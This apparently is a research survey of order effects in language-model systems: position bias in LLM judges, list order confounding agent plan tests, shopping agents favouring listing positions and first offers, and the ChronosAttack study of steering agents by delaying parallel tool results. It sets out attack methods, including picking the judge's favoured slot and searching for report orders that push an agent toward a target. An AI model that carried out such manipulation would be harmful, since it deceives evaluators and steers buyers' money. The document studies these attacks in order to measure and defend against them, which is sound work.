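If a judge reads applications in the order they arrive, an applicant could exploit it by applying early or late. A developer who runs an evaluation has more control and can put their own model's answers in the position the judge favors every time. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2024) showed early on that, with ChatGPT as the judge, changing the order of the answers could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, also warns about this kind of placement.

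The slot that judges favour can depend on the layout of the prompt. Zarei and colleagues asked four models to judge pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, after making the summaries similar in length. When the judges had to name a winner, they changed their choice after the summaries swapped places in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, they favoured the slot next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%. When the article came after them, these figures were 7% and 26%.

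We can use these numbers to estimate how much a developer could gain by controlling the order. Suppose two summarizers are equally good and each wins half of the consistent verdicts. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge and the article placed before the summaries, a summarizer whose summary always comes first would win about 76% of the comparisons, and the other would win about 24%. Searching for the best order for each article separately would raise the 76% only to 77%.

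A judge's preference for one slot may not hold in another setting. In *BayesJudge* (2026), another study of summaries, GPT-4o-mini picked the second slot in both orders for 273 pairs and the first for 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. An outside candidate who can't see the prompt or test the judge would have trouble predicting the better slot. The developer can do both, and is therefore the more realistic threat.

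Soumik found much smaller position effects in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, which compared five judges. Their position bias was at most 0.04, while their bias toward a style of presentation, usually formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Judges with such a small average bias may still reverse their choices often in both directions, but there is little to gain from always choosing the same slot.

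### A list order that changes an evaluation

Order can also mislead someone evaluating an agent rather than a set of answers. Developers often give an agent a written plan, and one way to test whether the plan matters is to remove it and see whether the agent behaves differently. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) shows that the order of a list can determine the result of this test.

The researchers had agents handle simulated customer-service requests for a shop and an airline, which required looking up records in a customer's account. They gave the agent a plan to read record A first, a plan to read record B first, or no plan. Record A was at the top of the account list and record B at the bottom. The researchers then reversed the list without changing the records or the plans. They ran each of 40 tasks three times per condition with each of three models.

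Without a plan, the agents usually read A first when it was at the top of the list. Reversing the list lowered the share of runs that began with A by 63.3 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The table shows the effect on the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, in the shop tasks.

| | Original list | Reversed list |
|---|---|---|
| Reads A first without a plan | 96.7% | 0% |
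| Reads A first with plan A | 100% | 100% |
| Apparent effect of plan A | 3.3 points | 100 points |
| Apparent effect of plan B | 100 points | 0 points |

Switching from plan B to plan A raised the share of runs that read A first by 96.7 to 100 percentage points for every model and type of task, in both list orders. Someone who tested only plan A on the original list might miss this effect and conclude that Luna pays little attention to plans. This is the default trap, in which a small change after removing a plan is mistaken for evidence that the agent would not respond to a different plan. To avoid it, the researchers recommend testing plans in both directions and reporting the list order and what the agent does without a plan.

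Reading from the top is sensible when the agent has no reason to start elsewhere, and in these tasks either record could come first without changing the account. In a separate test of whole tasks, the plans strongly affected what the agents read first but had no clear effect on how many shop and airline tasks they completed. The person presenting the evaluation therefore has the most to gain from the list order. A company selling a planning tool could make its plans look powerful by arranging the lists so that the agent would otherwise start with a different record. A clear instruction is an easy defence for a designer who knows which record the agent should read first, since it overrode the list order almost completely.

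### Judging both ways

The usual remedy for a judge's position effects is to run every comparison in both orders and combine the verdicts. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only when the verdicts agree, and records a tie otherwise. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) settles disagreements at random.

If the judge gives graded verdicts, the tester can average out its preference for a slot. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a scale from +2, when the candidate in the first slot is much better, to -2, when the one in the second slot is. Let $q$ be the judge's preference for one candidate over the other and $b$ its preference for the first slot. The verdict is $q+b$ when the preferred candidate comes first and $-q+b$ when it comes second, so half their difference is $q$. Verdicts of +2 and 0, for example, give $q=1$ and $b=1$.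 The formula fails near the ends of the scale. If $q=2$ and $b=1$, the first verdict should be +3, but the judge can only give +2. The second verdict is -1, so the estimate of $q$ is 1.5 instead of 2.

Judging each pair in both orders removes the advantage of choosing a slot, but it doubles the number of calls and can leave many pairs undecided when the judge only names a winner. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, 66% of the decisive pairs in Mazur's benchmark would be ties. If a tie counts as half a win, a candidate that won every consistent verdict would score only 67%. An inconsistent judge therefore helps the weaker candidate, and a developer with a weak model might deliberately choose such a judge.

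A tie produced by a reversal doesn't mean the candidates are equally good, or even that the judge has no preference. In the paint example, the judge prefers sky blue, but judging the pair in both orders at temperature 0 gives a tie. Zarei and colleagues also found that the summaries in reversed pairs were hardly more alike than those in pairs with a consistent winner, with average similarity scores of 0.876 and 0.868. Pairs the judges called equal in both orders were somewhat more alike, at 0.893. It makes sense to record stable ties and reversals separately and treat a reversal as a missing verdict.

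Yin and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison at a higher temperature to recover the missing preference, but detecting a weak preference can take hundreds of calls. A developer who can read the probabilities of the two answers could get much the same information from two calls, one in each order. Varying the prompt's wording may also help. Columbia Business School (2025) reports that its researchers Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia cancelled a bias toward the first option by combining results from several versions of the prompt. With more than two candidates, a tester can average over many orders, as with decision models.

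Another approach is to let the judge itself call a tie. In Zarei and colleagues' tests, adding this option to the ordinary prompt made verdicts less consistent in six of eight settings. When the article came first and ties weren't allowed, GPT-5-mini reversed its verdict on 27% of pairs. Allowing ties reduced this to 13%, but the model called a tie in only one of the two orders for another 26% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never called a tie, yet its reversals rose from 53% to 70% in the same layout when it had the option.

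The tie option worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of each summary and then compared the summaries on four separate criteria. Together, the analysis and the tie option cut inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%, compared with judging the same criteria without either. Much of this consistency came from ties, which the judges called in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons. They picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%.

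## Shopping agents, listing position and the first offer

A shopping agent searches for products, compares them and buys one for its user. Several products usually satisfy the request, so the agent's leanings determine which seller gets the money. List position and the order in which offers arrive can both influence this choice. The shop or search engine normally controls where a product appears on the page, while a seller can make its offer arrive first by replying quickly. Several experiments show that position can cost buyers money. The effect of replying first looks much larger, but the main experiment does not establish whether buyers lose anything as a result.

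### Products on a page

In 2025, researchers built a mock web shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions from trial to trial and had three models each buy a product in almost 4,000 trials. Because chance decided where each product stood, quality could not explain why some positions did better than others. The researchers then fitted a choice model, which gives each product a score $U$ based on its price, rating, reviews, labels and position. The probability that the agent buys product $j$ is

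$$P_j=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all eight products. From the fitted scores we can calculate how often each position would win if the eight products were identical. Without any position effect, each position would win 12.5% of the time, and the bottom row as a whole would win 50%.

| Model | Top row, column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Whole bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
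| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 41% |

The top left corner is by far the best position with GPT-4.1, and a seller who paid for it would get three times an equal share. The same seller would get slightly less than an equal share with Claude Sonnet 4, which favours the middle of the top row.

The models also favoured certain positions when they read a plain text list instead of a page, so visual layout isn't the only cause of the bias. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Instructing the models to ignore position made little difference.

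On many real sites, an agent has to open product pages one at a time. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models a test shop with two product pages open in separate browser tabs and told them to put the better product in the cart. The products in each of the 50 pairs differed by at most 10 points out of 100 in rating and at most 50% in price. They then repeated the test with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after editing the pages to make the prices equal too. For five of the models, the table shows how many percentage points more often an agent chose a product when it viewed that product first.

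| Model | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | -2.1 | -5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -9.2 | -38.3 | -23.5 |
| GPT-4o | -10.0 | -26.5 | -39.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | -2.0 | -10.5 | -47.4 |

A gap of -47.4 points means Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first product it viewed about 26% of the time and the second about 74%. Only four of the 17 models had a statistically significant order effect with the original pairs, but 13 did when the products had equal ratings, and 12 of those favoured the second product. The counts were the same when prices were also equal.

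For most of these models, order was largely a tie-breaker. They normally chose the product with the better rating or lower price, and order affected the choice when the products matched on both. As with judges, tie-breaking does little harm if the options are equal, but these pairs still differed in their descriptions. GPT-4.1 Nano instead bought the first product almost regardless of rating or price, so anyone who controlled the order could have sold it the worse one.

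Thirty people who chose between the original pairs showed an order effect of 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Several models showed an effect no larger than that on the same pairs. The models' order effects were largest on the matched pairs, but Cherep and colleagues did not give those pairs to people, so we don't know whether people would also rely on order when choosing between them.

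A larger audit, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), put descriptions of two closely matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, in a single prompt and had models recommend one. GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. In many trials one product had a higher price or a sales claim such as "Recommended by audio experts," so this average covers very different situations. When the claim was weak, the first option was chosen about 65% of the time. When the products were identical, including in price, every model in the comparison chose the first one practically every time. Jev, the decision model discussed earlier, chose the first option in 60.1% of its trials and always did so when nothing distinguished the products.

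Some newer models still choose by position. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models a choice between real New York hotels and ran every task in both orders. Five small open models booked the first hotel in 88% to 100% of cases. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, passed Kireyev's test for responding to the hotels themselves, but the test was lenient, since a model failed only if it chose the first option more than 85% or less than 15% of the time. Some models that passed still strongly favored one position. Mistral-Nemo 12B booked the first hotel 80.7% of the time, and most of Alibaba's Qwen3 models booked it only about 20% of the time.

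In a long list, position can also affect whether the agent looks at a product. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) examined inspection separately from the final choice in 7,000 shopping sessions with five models. Agents looked at more listings than human shoppers do, and a low rank reduced the chance of inspection less than it does for people. But agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, a pattern not found in the human data. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models were set to reason little before acting. More reasoning reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that showed such a penalty.

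### Why the favoured position changes

These results seem to contradict one another, even for the same model. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the top left product in the mock shop, but leaned toward the second of two tabs. GPT-4o chose the first of two identical products in a prompt, but favoured the second tab by almost 40 points when ratings and prices were equal. OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o between the two experiments, and the tasks also differ in ways that could reverse the effect.

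When both product descriptions are in one prompt, the model reads them together and answers with a single word. With tabs, the agent reads one page, writes down its thoughts, then opens and reads the other. The second page is then the most recent thing in its input. The agent can also add the second product to the cart from the current page, but must go back to buy the first. Either the recency or the extra step could explain the preference for the second tab, and Cherep and colleagues did not test them separately.

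Product similarity affects the size of the order effect more than its direction. Order appears to have almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro when we test it only on products with different ratings and prices, but a large one when the products are matched. Both results are accurate, but a real shop contains both kinds of choice. The inspection stage adds another difference, because an agent can't neglect the middle of a list that has only two products.

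The best position therefore depends on the model and how it reads the shop, so a seller can't just aim for the top of the page. A new version of the model may also change which position is best. As with judges, the advantage goes to whoever can run tests, which in this case is the platform.

### What a position is worth in money

Buecheler and colleagues measure influence by its price-equivalent, the extra price at which a favoured product's share of the choices falls to half. They use this measure because a rate such as 56.3% doesn't measure how much a buyer could lose. To find the price-equivalent of the first position, they used two identical products and raised the price of one.

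Suppose GPT-4o is choosing between two pairs of headphones that each cost $130. It picks the first pair practically every time. When one pair costs 2% more, or $132.60, GPT-4o picks that pair in only 2% of trials. The more expensive pair comes first in half of the trials, so if GPT-4o picks it only when it comes first, it picks it in 4% of those trials. A straight line from 100% at no markup to 4% at a 2% markup crosses 50% at a markup of about 1%, which makes being first worth about $1.30.

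| Model | Price-equivalent of the first position | On a $130 product |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | $1.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% | $2.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | $4.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | $18.20 |
| Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B | at least 80% | at least $104 |

These estimates are rough. They rest on six pairs of products, and the plausible range for Claude Haiku 4.5 runs from 1% to 11%. The price-equivalent is the strength of the position effect divided by the model's sensitivity to price, so it can be high even when the position effect is not unusually strong. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, barely reacts to price.

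The mock shop gives very different values. For Claude Sonnet 4, standing in the top row instead of the bottom row adds 1.224 to a product's score, while price lowers the score by 1.623 times its natural logarithm. A seller who moves to the top row can therefore multiply the price by a factor $r$ without losing sales, where

$$1.623\ln r=1.224,\qquad r=e^{1.224/1.623}\approx2.13.$$

A $50 product could sell for about $106. The same calculation gives about $96 with GPT-4.1 and $58.50 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

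Position was worth 1% in one experiment and more than 100% in another. The models differ, but the main reason is probably that the products were easier to compare in the first experiment. If two products are identical apart from price, a difference of a dollar or two settles the choice. When eight products differ in rating, reviews and price, a small saving matters less, so the same position effect can offset a much larger price difference.

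Buecheler and colleagues' results support this explanation. They gave one product the claim "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." With this claim, GPT-4o was about a quarter as sensitive to price as it was with identical products. The product could cost 16.2% more than its rival if it came first, but 10.1% more if it came second. On $130 headphones, those premiums are about $21 and $13, so the first position was worth about $8, compared with $1.30 without the claim. The effect was even larger for Jev. With a bolder claim of 100,000 customers, the product could cost at least 26% more when it came first and 4.2% more when it came second. A platform can therefore make a seller's advertising more effective by moving the product up the list.

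Some economic simulations assume that a product's position outweighs everything else. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) assumes that the first position adds 1.30 to a product's score, while the usual differences in quality and price amount to only about 0.15. Its conclusions depend on that assumption, which looks far too strong for a model like GPT-4o comparing two near-identical products.

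### The first seller to reply

The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect in a simulated market built by Microsoft. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), every customer and business has an agent. A customer's agent searches for restaurants or building contractors, receives a list of names and descriptions, and writes to some of them. The businesses' agents can answer questions or send an order proposal, which is a formal offer with items and prices. The customer's agent then pays for one of the proposals.

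Each customer wants certain items and certain features, such as parking. If a purchase includes all of them, the customer gains the value of the order minus its price. Otherwise the customer loses the price. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the items, so a meal that costs $12 on average is worth $24. A customer who needs parking and pays $10 for that meal gains $14 if the restaurant has parking and loses $10 if it doesn't.

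The researchers tested listing position by changing only the order of three identical businesses in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Only a small model, Qwen3-4B, had a strong bias, choosing the third restaurant 57.1% of the time and the third contractor 66.7% of the time.

The order of the proposals mattered far more. Agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some settings. The lowest rate was GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

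Agents accepted first proposals 10 to 30 times as often as third proposals. Bansal and colleagues describe this as an advantage for "response speed over quality", but that would follow only if the later proposals were better, and the researchers describe no such test. If the three offers were equally good, as the businesses in the listing test were, accepting the first one saved time without leaving the customer worse off. The result shows that the agents' choices depended heavily on arrival order, but not that they would turn down a better offer to take an early one.

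Even when offers differ, an agent can have good reason not to wait. Suppose prices are spread evenly between $10 and $14 and have nothing to do with how fast a seller replies. The first offer costs $12 on average, and the cheapest of three costs $11. Waiting for all three saves $1 on average, which is worth it only if the delay costs the customer less than that. An agent that has already received an offer of $10.20 should accept it, since waiting could save at most 20 cents.

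Other results from the same market are weak and conflicting evidence on whether buyers lose out. When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that contacting unsuitable businesses makes a poor early offer more likely, and that the agents then accept it. Longer lists may also have led the agents to contact the wrong businesses in the first place, and most models contacted only a few, however many were listed.

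However, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search gave them the three best-matching businesses, and they did better than a customer who picks at random among all the businesses that meet the requirements. If fast sellers are no cheaper than slow ones, an agent that always took the first suitable offer should do only about as well as that random customer. These two models must therefore have made some use of prices, perhaps by asking about them before any formal proposal arrived.

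A better test would combine this market with the price-equivalent method. The first seller would offer a meal at $12, and the researchers would lower the price of an otherwise identical later offer until the agent chose each offer half the time. If that happened at $11.90, replying first would be worth only 10 cents to the seller. If it happened at $8, replying first would be worth $4, and customers could overpay by about that much for a meal. The agent would also have to know that more offers were coming, because otherwise it could reasonably accept the first one.

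The 60% to 100% figure describes the models of 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated this test on 2026 models. Bansal and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and some smaller open models. Newer versions have since replaced the commercial ones. The mock shop and the two-tab experiment used models of the same generation. Kireyev's hotel test includes GPT-5.4, and Buecheler and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a September 2026 version of Jev, but both studies are about position in a list.

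Going first can also matter in a negotiation with a single seller. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that the final price of a camera was generally higher when the seller opened at $550 instead of $520. The average price was lower when the buyer made the opening offer than when the seller did. This differs from the effect of listing position because an opening price gives the other side new information to respond to.

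### Exploiting the order, and preventing it

A platform has the most direct control over listings. It can show each popular model the same products in different orders to find out which position that model favours. If it can also tell which model is shopping, it can put the product that pays the highest commission in that position. How much it can gain depends on how large a markup the model will accept for a product in that position. Given two identical pairs of headphones, GPT-4o would reject a 2% markup almost every time, while GPT-4o mini would still buy the first pair about half the time at a 14% markup. A platform that also relays the sellers' messages could decide whose offer arrives first.

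A seller can benefit from speed without controlling the page. It can automate its replies and immediately send a complete order proposal, which is what the buyer's agent can pay for. If agents do accept any early offer that meets the requirements, the seller could also raise its price. In the example above, a customer would still gain from a $20 meal, but $8 less than from one at the average price. The published results show only that a fast seller wins more orders, not that it could charge more for them. But winning more orders could be enough to lead competitors to spend money on faster replies instead of better or cheaper products, a risk that Bansal and colleagues point out.

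A regulator could require developers or platforms to publish price-equivalents for each model, both for near-identical products and for longer lists of varied ones. Average choice rates are not enough, because a model that always takes the first product appears indifferent between products when tested in both orders. For reply speed, a regulator could require platforms to record when each offer was sent and when the buyer's agent received it, and to treat all offers sent within a set period as simultaneous. This would remove the advantage of replying a fraction of a second faster.

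The designer of a shopping agent can shuffle the listings before the model reads them. This stops the platform from choosing which product benefits from the favoured position, but it doesn't make the agent choose any better. A model that always books the first hotel will now book one at random. Shuffling also discards any useful information in the ranking. The designer can also ask the model in both orders, as in the swap test for judges. If the two answers differ, the order decided the purchase, and the designer can apply a fixed rule, such as buying the cheaper product.

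Instructions can help indirectly. In the mock shop, telling the models to ignore position and prioritize price made them much more sensitive to price, but some position bias remained. The same bias should then cost the buyer less, because the price-equivalent is the effect of position divided by price sensitivity. When a request has clear criteria, such as the cheapest room with free cancellation, ordinary software can filter and sort the options so that the model doesn't have to choose.

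When offers arrive over time, the natural remedy is to collect them before choosing. The agent's software would ask every seller for a proposal, hold the replies until a deadline, and show them to the model together in random order. Arrival order would then not affect the choice among offers that came in on time. This may work, because the stronger models in Microsoft's market showed little position bias when choosing from a list of businesses. But those lists contained names and descriptions instead of formal offers, and Bansal and colleagues didn't test the remedy.

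Slow sellers still lose if the deadline is too short, and the user waits for offers that may never come if it is too long. In the earlier example, waiting for three offers instead of one saves an average of $1, but waiting for a fourth saves only another 20 cents. A sensible deadline therefore depends on how much prices vary and how urgent the purchase is. Anyone who can delay a competitor's offer past the deadline can still keep it out of the comparison. Other agents that wait for results from their tools have the same weakness.

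## Tool results delayed to change an agent's choice

An agent can request information from several tools at once. To choose a cloud-backup service, for instance, it might request reports on reliability, risk and cost, which arrive at different times. Someone who can delay one of these reports can change the order in which the agent reads them without altering their content. *ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026) tested whether reordering alone can change the agent's choice. The original experiments used three reports per decision. An extended version from December 2026, written with Masih Moafi, added tasks with four reports, a stronger attacker and more defences.

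Delaying tool results by a fraction of a second took one model from never choosing the option the attacker wanted to choosing it in most trials. The same delays barely affected another model and made a third choose that option less often.

### When a delay reaches the model

A language model uses a tool by writing a request, known as a tool call. The software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. With parallel tool calls, the model writes several requests in one turn, and the software can run them at the same time.

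Whether a delay matters depends on how the software returns the results. Anthropic's guide *Parallel tool use* tells developers who use its Claude models to return all the results of a turn in one message, each with the identifier of its request. The model then continues only after the slowest tool has finished. If the software also lists the results in the order of the requests, a delay doesn't change what the model reads. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found that LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, returned the results in the order of the requests in all 33 turns in which a model made several calls at once.

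The tools' effects on the outside world can still happen out of order. Khan asked models to set up a database in five steps, using simulated tools of different speeds. In 24 of the 33 turns, the steps took effect in a different order from the one the model wrote, so live traffic could go to a database that did not exist yet. The transcript showed nothing unusual. An attacker who delays a tool in a system like this changes what the agent does without changing what it reads. Running the calls one at a time removed the problem.

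Other systems pass on each result as soon as it is ready. Google's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* describes a service for voice agents in which the conversation continues while tools run, and the developer's software sends each result when its tool finishes. *Concurrency without Model Changes* (2026) presents similar software for ordinary language models, which adds finished results to the input between turns. In these systems a slower result appears later in the text, so whoever controls the delays partly controls the order. *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (2026) examines how timing can also affect what an agent searches for next.

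### An attacker who can only delay

Suppose report $i$ would naturally arrive at time $t_i$. The attacker can add a delay $\delta_i$, so that it arrives at

$$t_i'=t_i+\delta_i,\qquad 0\le\delta_i\le\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the longest delay the attacker can impose. The attacker can't change, add, remove, copy or speed up a report. Vashagh compared digital fingerprints of the reports to confirm that their contents stayed the same.

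To produce a chosen order with as little delay as possible, the attacker takes the reports in that order and has each one arrive at its natural time or one millisecond after the previous report, whichever is later. If four reports would naturally arrive after 50, 100, 150 and 200 milliseconds, the attacker can put the first one last by delaying it 151 milliseconds, so that it arrives at 201. The other three need no delay.

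The model in these experiments has no access to a clock, so a delay changes its input only by changing the order of the reports. Vashagh and Moafi checked this by simulating slower tools, with natural arrival times between 2.35 and 7.9 seconds, and got identical prompts. But with those tools, the attacker would have to delay the first report by more than 5.5 seconds to put it last, and a real system might time out before then.

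The attacker could be anyone who controls a message queue, a proxy or other software between the tools and the agent. But in both of the original tasks the attack delayed only one report, so the company supplying that report could have done it alone if it knew roughly when the others would arrive. In Microsoft's simulated market, sellers gained by replying first. Here a supplier could gain by replying late. (Vashagh has also applied the idea to a heart monitor, by reordering heartbeats.)

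The researchers tested two kinds of attacker. A fixed attacker picks one order in advance and uses it against every model. An adaptive attacker first runs the model on every possible order and picks the one that most often leads to the target. To do this, it needs to know what the reports will contain and have a copy of the agent to practise on. Four reports can arrive in 24 orders, so trying each order ten times takes 240 runs.

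### Measuring sensitivity and steering separately

The target rate is the share of trials in which the agent picks the option the attacker wants. The attack's effect is the target rate under the attacker's order minus the rate under the natural order.

Suppose an agent chooses between A and B, and the attacker wants it to choose B. In the natural order, the agent chooses A in all ten trials. In the attacker's order, it chooses B in five of ten. The target rate, which is the share of trials where the agent chooses B, rises from 0% to 50%, an effect of 50 percentage points.

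Some of the disagreement between these trials is repeat variation, meaning that the agent chooses differently when the same order is run again. If the agent's choices keep the same shares in further runs, two runs in the natural order will never disagree and two runs in the attacker's order will disagree half the time, for an average of 25% within an order. A run in the natural order and a run in the attacker's order will disagree 50% of the time. The 25-point difference is due to order. If the agent had split its choices evenly in both orders, disagreement within and between orders would both be 50%, and order would explain none of it.

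Mutual information answers a related question, which is how much better we can predict the decision if we know the order. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the agent makes decision $y$ with probability $p(y)$, the entropy is

$$H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between the order $\Pi$ and the decision $Y$ is the entropy of the decision minus the average entropy that remains once we know the order:

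$$I(\Pi;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid\Pi).$$

In the example, the agent chooses A in 75% of all trials and B in 25%, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. The entropy is 0 bits under the natural order and 1 bit under the attacker's order, for an average of 0.5 bits. The mutual information between order and choice is the difference, 0.31 bits. It would be 0 bits if order made no difference, and 1 bit if one order always led to A and the other always led to B.

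Mutual information measures how much an agent's choice depends on the order of tool results, but not whether an attacker can use that order to get a particular choice. If an agent always chooses B in one order and C in another, and the two orders are equally likely, the mutual information is 1 bit, even if the attacker wants A and neither order produces it.

Small samples inflate estimates of mutual information, because random differences between a few trials look like an effect of order. To correct for this, Vashagh and Moafi repeatedly shuffled the order labels among the trials, recalculated the mutual information each time, and subtracted the average from the original estimate.

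### Choices based on three reports

In the original experiments, each task had three options, and the attacker always wanted the model to choose A. The model read the reports one at a time and, after each one, made a choice it could later revise. The prompt included instructions to consider all the evidence together and not to treat arrival order as a sign of importance.

In the cloud-backup task, the reports arrived in the order reliability, risk, cost when none was delayed. Delaying the reliability report by 136 milliseconds moved it to the end. In the other task, choosing a shipping company, delaying the delivery report by 66 milliseconds moved it from first to second, behind a report on claims. Vashagh found both orders using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and then used them unchanged on three other models. The table gives the target rates over 30 trials per order.

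| Model | Backup, natural order | Backup, attacker's order | Shipping, natural order | Shipping, attacker's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 83% | 10% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7% | 13% | 13% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 7% | 100% | 80% |

The attack steered GPT-5.6 Sol in both tasks and Claude in one. DeepSeek chose the target only two more times out of 30 in each task, which could easily be chance. Gemini already chose the target every time in the natural order, so no attack could have raised its rate. But its rate fell from 100% to 7% in the backup task, which shows that it was at least as sensitive to order as GPT-5.6 Sol. The same delay would have greatly helped a company competing with A.

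These percentages can shift by 20 points even when the order stays the same. In another test, the researcher ran the natural order again with 15 trials per model. Claude chose the backup target 27% of the time instead of 47%, and DeepSeek chose the shipping target 33% of the time instead of 13%. Shifts of 80 or 90 points are much too large for this variation to explain.

The effect could come from the order of the text or from the provisional choices, which stay in the model's input and might influence later ones. To separate the two, Vashagh also gave the models all three reports in a single prompt. Claude's target rate in the backup task rose from 0% in the natural order to 100% in the attacker's order. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 10% to 60%, and even DeepSeek's from 0% to 50%. The order of the text alone was therefore enough to change these models' choices. Gemini chose the target every time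 in both orders, so its collapse in the backup task seems to depend on reading the reports one by one. These tests used only ten trials per order.

A larger change in the order wasn't always more effective. In the shipping task, reversing the relative order of one pair of reports raised GPT-5.6 Sol's target rate from 7% to 87%, but reversing two pairs raised it only to 60%. For Gemini, reversing one pair lowered the rate from 100% to 93%, and reversing two lowered it to 7%. An operator therefore can't assume that an order close to the natural one is safe.

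### Four reports on tree planting

In the main task of the extended version, a model read four reports and then made a decision about tree planting. Vashagh and Moafi tested all 24 orders of the reports on GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6, Qwen3 and Claude 4.6. Every model's decisions depended on order to some degree. The mutual information ranged from 0.15 bits for Terra to 0.90 bits for Qwen3. After correction for chance, it was 0.07 bits for Terra, 0.32 for Claude, 0.40 for Gemini and 0.80 for Qwen3.

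Qwen3's decision depended almost entirely on the order of the reports. It chose the attacker's target in 0 of 30 trials when the reports came in their natural order and in 30 of 30 when the reports were swapped.

Terra chose the target in 3% of trials both in the natural order and under the fixed-order attack. But when the researchers searched all 24 orders for the one most effective for the attacker, Terra's rate of choosing the target rose from 0% to 60%. Testing only the fixed order would have made Terra look safe.

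Terra was so easy to steer, despite being the least order-sensitive of the four models, because mutual information averages over all the orders and an attacker needs only one that works. For example, a model that chooses the target 60% of the time in one order and never in the other 23 has a mutual information of only about 0.13 bits. A low score therefore gives little protection against someone who can search the possible orders.

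Searching for the best order can also produce false successes. If a model chooses the target 20% of the time regardless of order, and we try each of the 24 orders ten times, the highest target rate will typically be around 50% by chance. The researchers guarded against this by running 30 new trials after choosing an order. In a separate check, they chose the best order using half of the original trials and measured it on the other half. The target rate was 100 percentage points higher than in the natural order for Qwen3 and 60 points higher for Gemini. Terra's highest rate in the original trials was only 40%, lower than in the new trials, which is another sign that ten trials give an imprecise estimate for a single order.

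The researchers also tested one order at each distance from the natural one, without looking at earlier results. The distance is the number of pairs of reports whose relative order has changed, from 0 for the natural order to 6 for its reverse. Each target rate in the table comes from 15 trials.

| Pairs changed | Qwen3 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.6 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87% | 40% | 7% |
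| 1 | 0% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 67% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 4 | 100% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3 switches abruptly between distances 3 and 4. Claude falls to 0% at distance 3 and then recovers, so reversing all the reports affects it less than a partial rearrangement. No order in this sample steers Terra, but the full search found one that does.

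Most models changed their provisional choice about once per trial, usually after the second report, while Qwen3 did so about twice. The final decision rarely differed from the last provisional one. This suggests that evidence can matter more at some stages than others, but it doesn't explain why a particular order works. Gemini's choices also depended on the options' labels.

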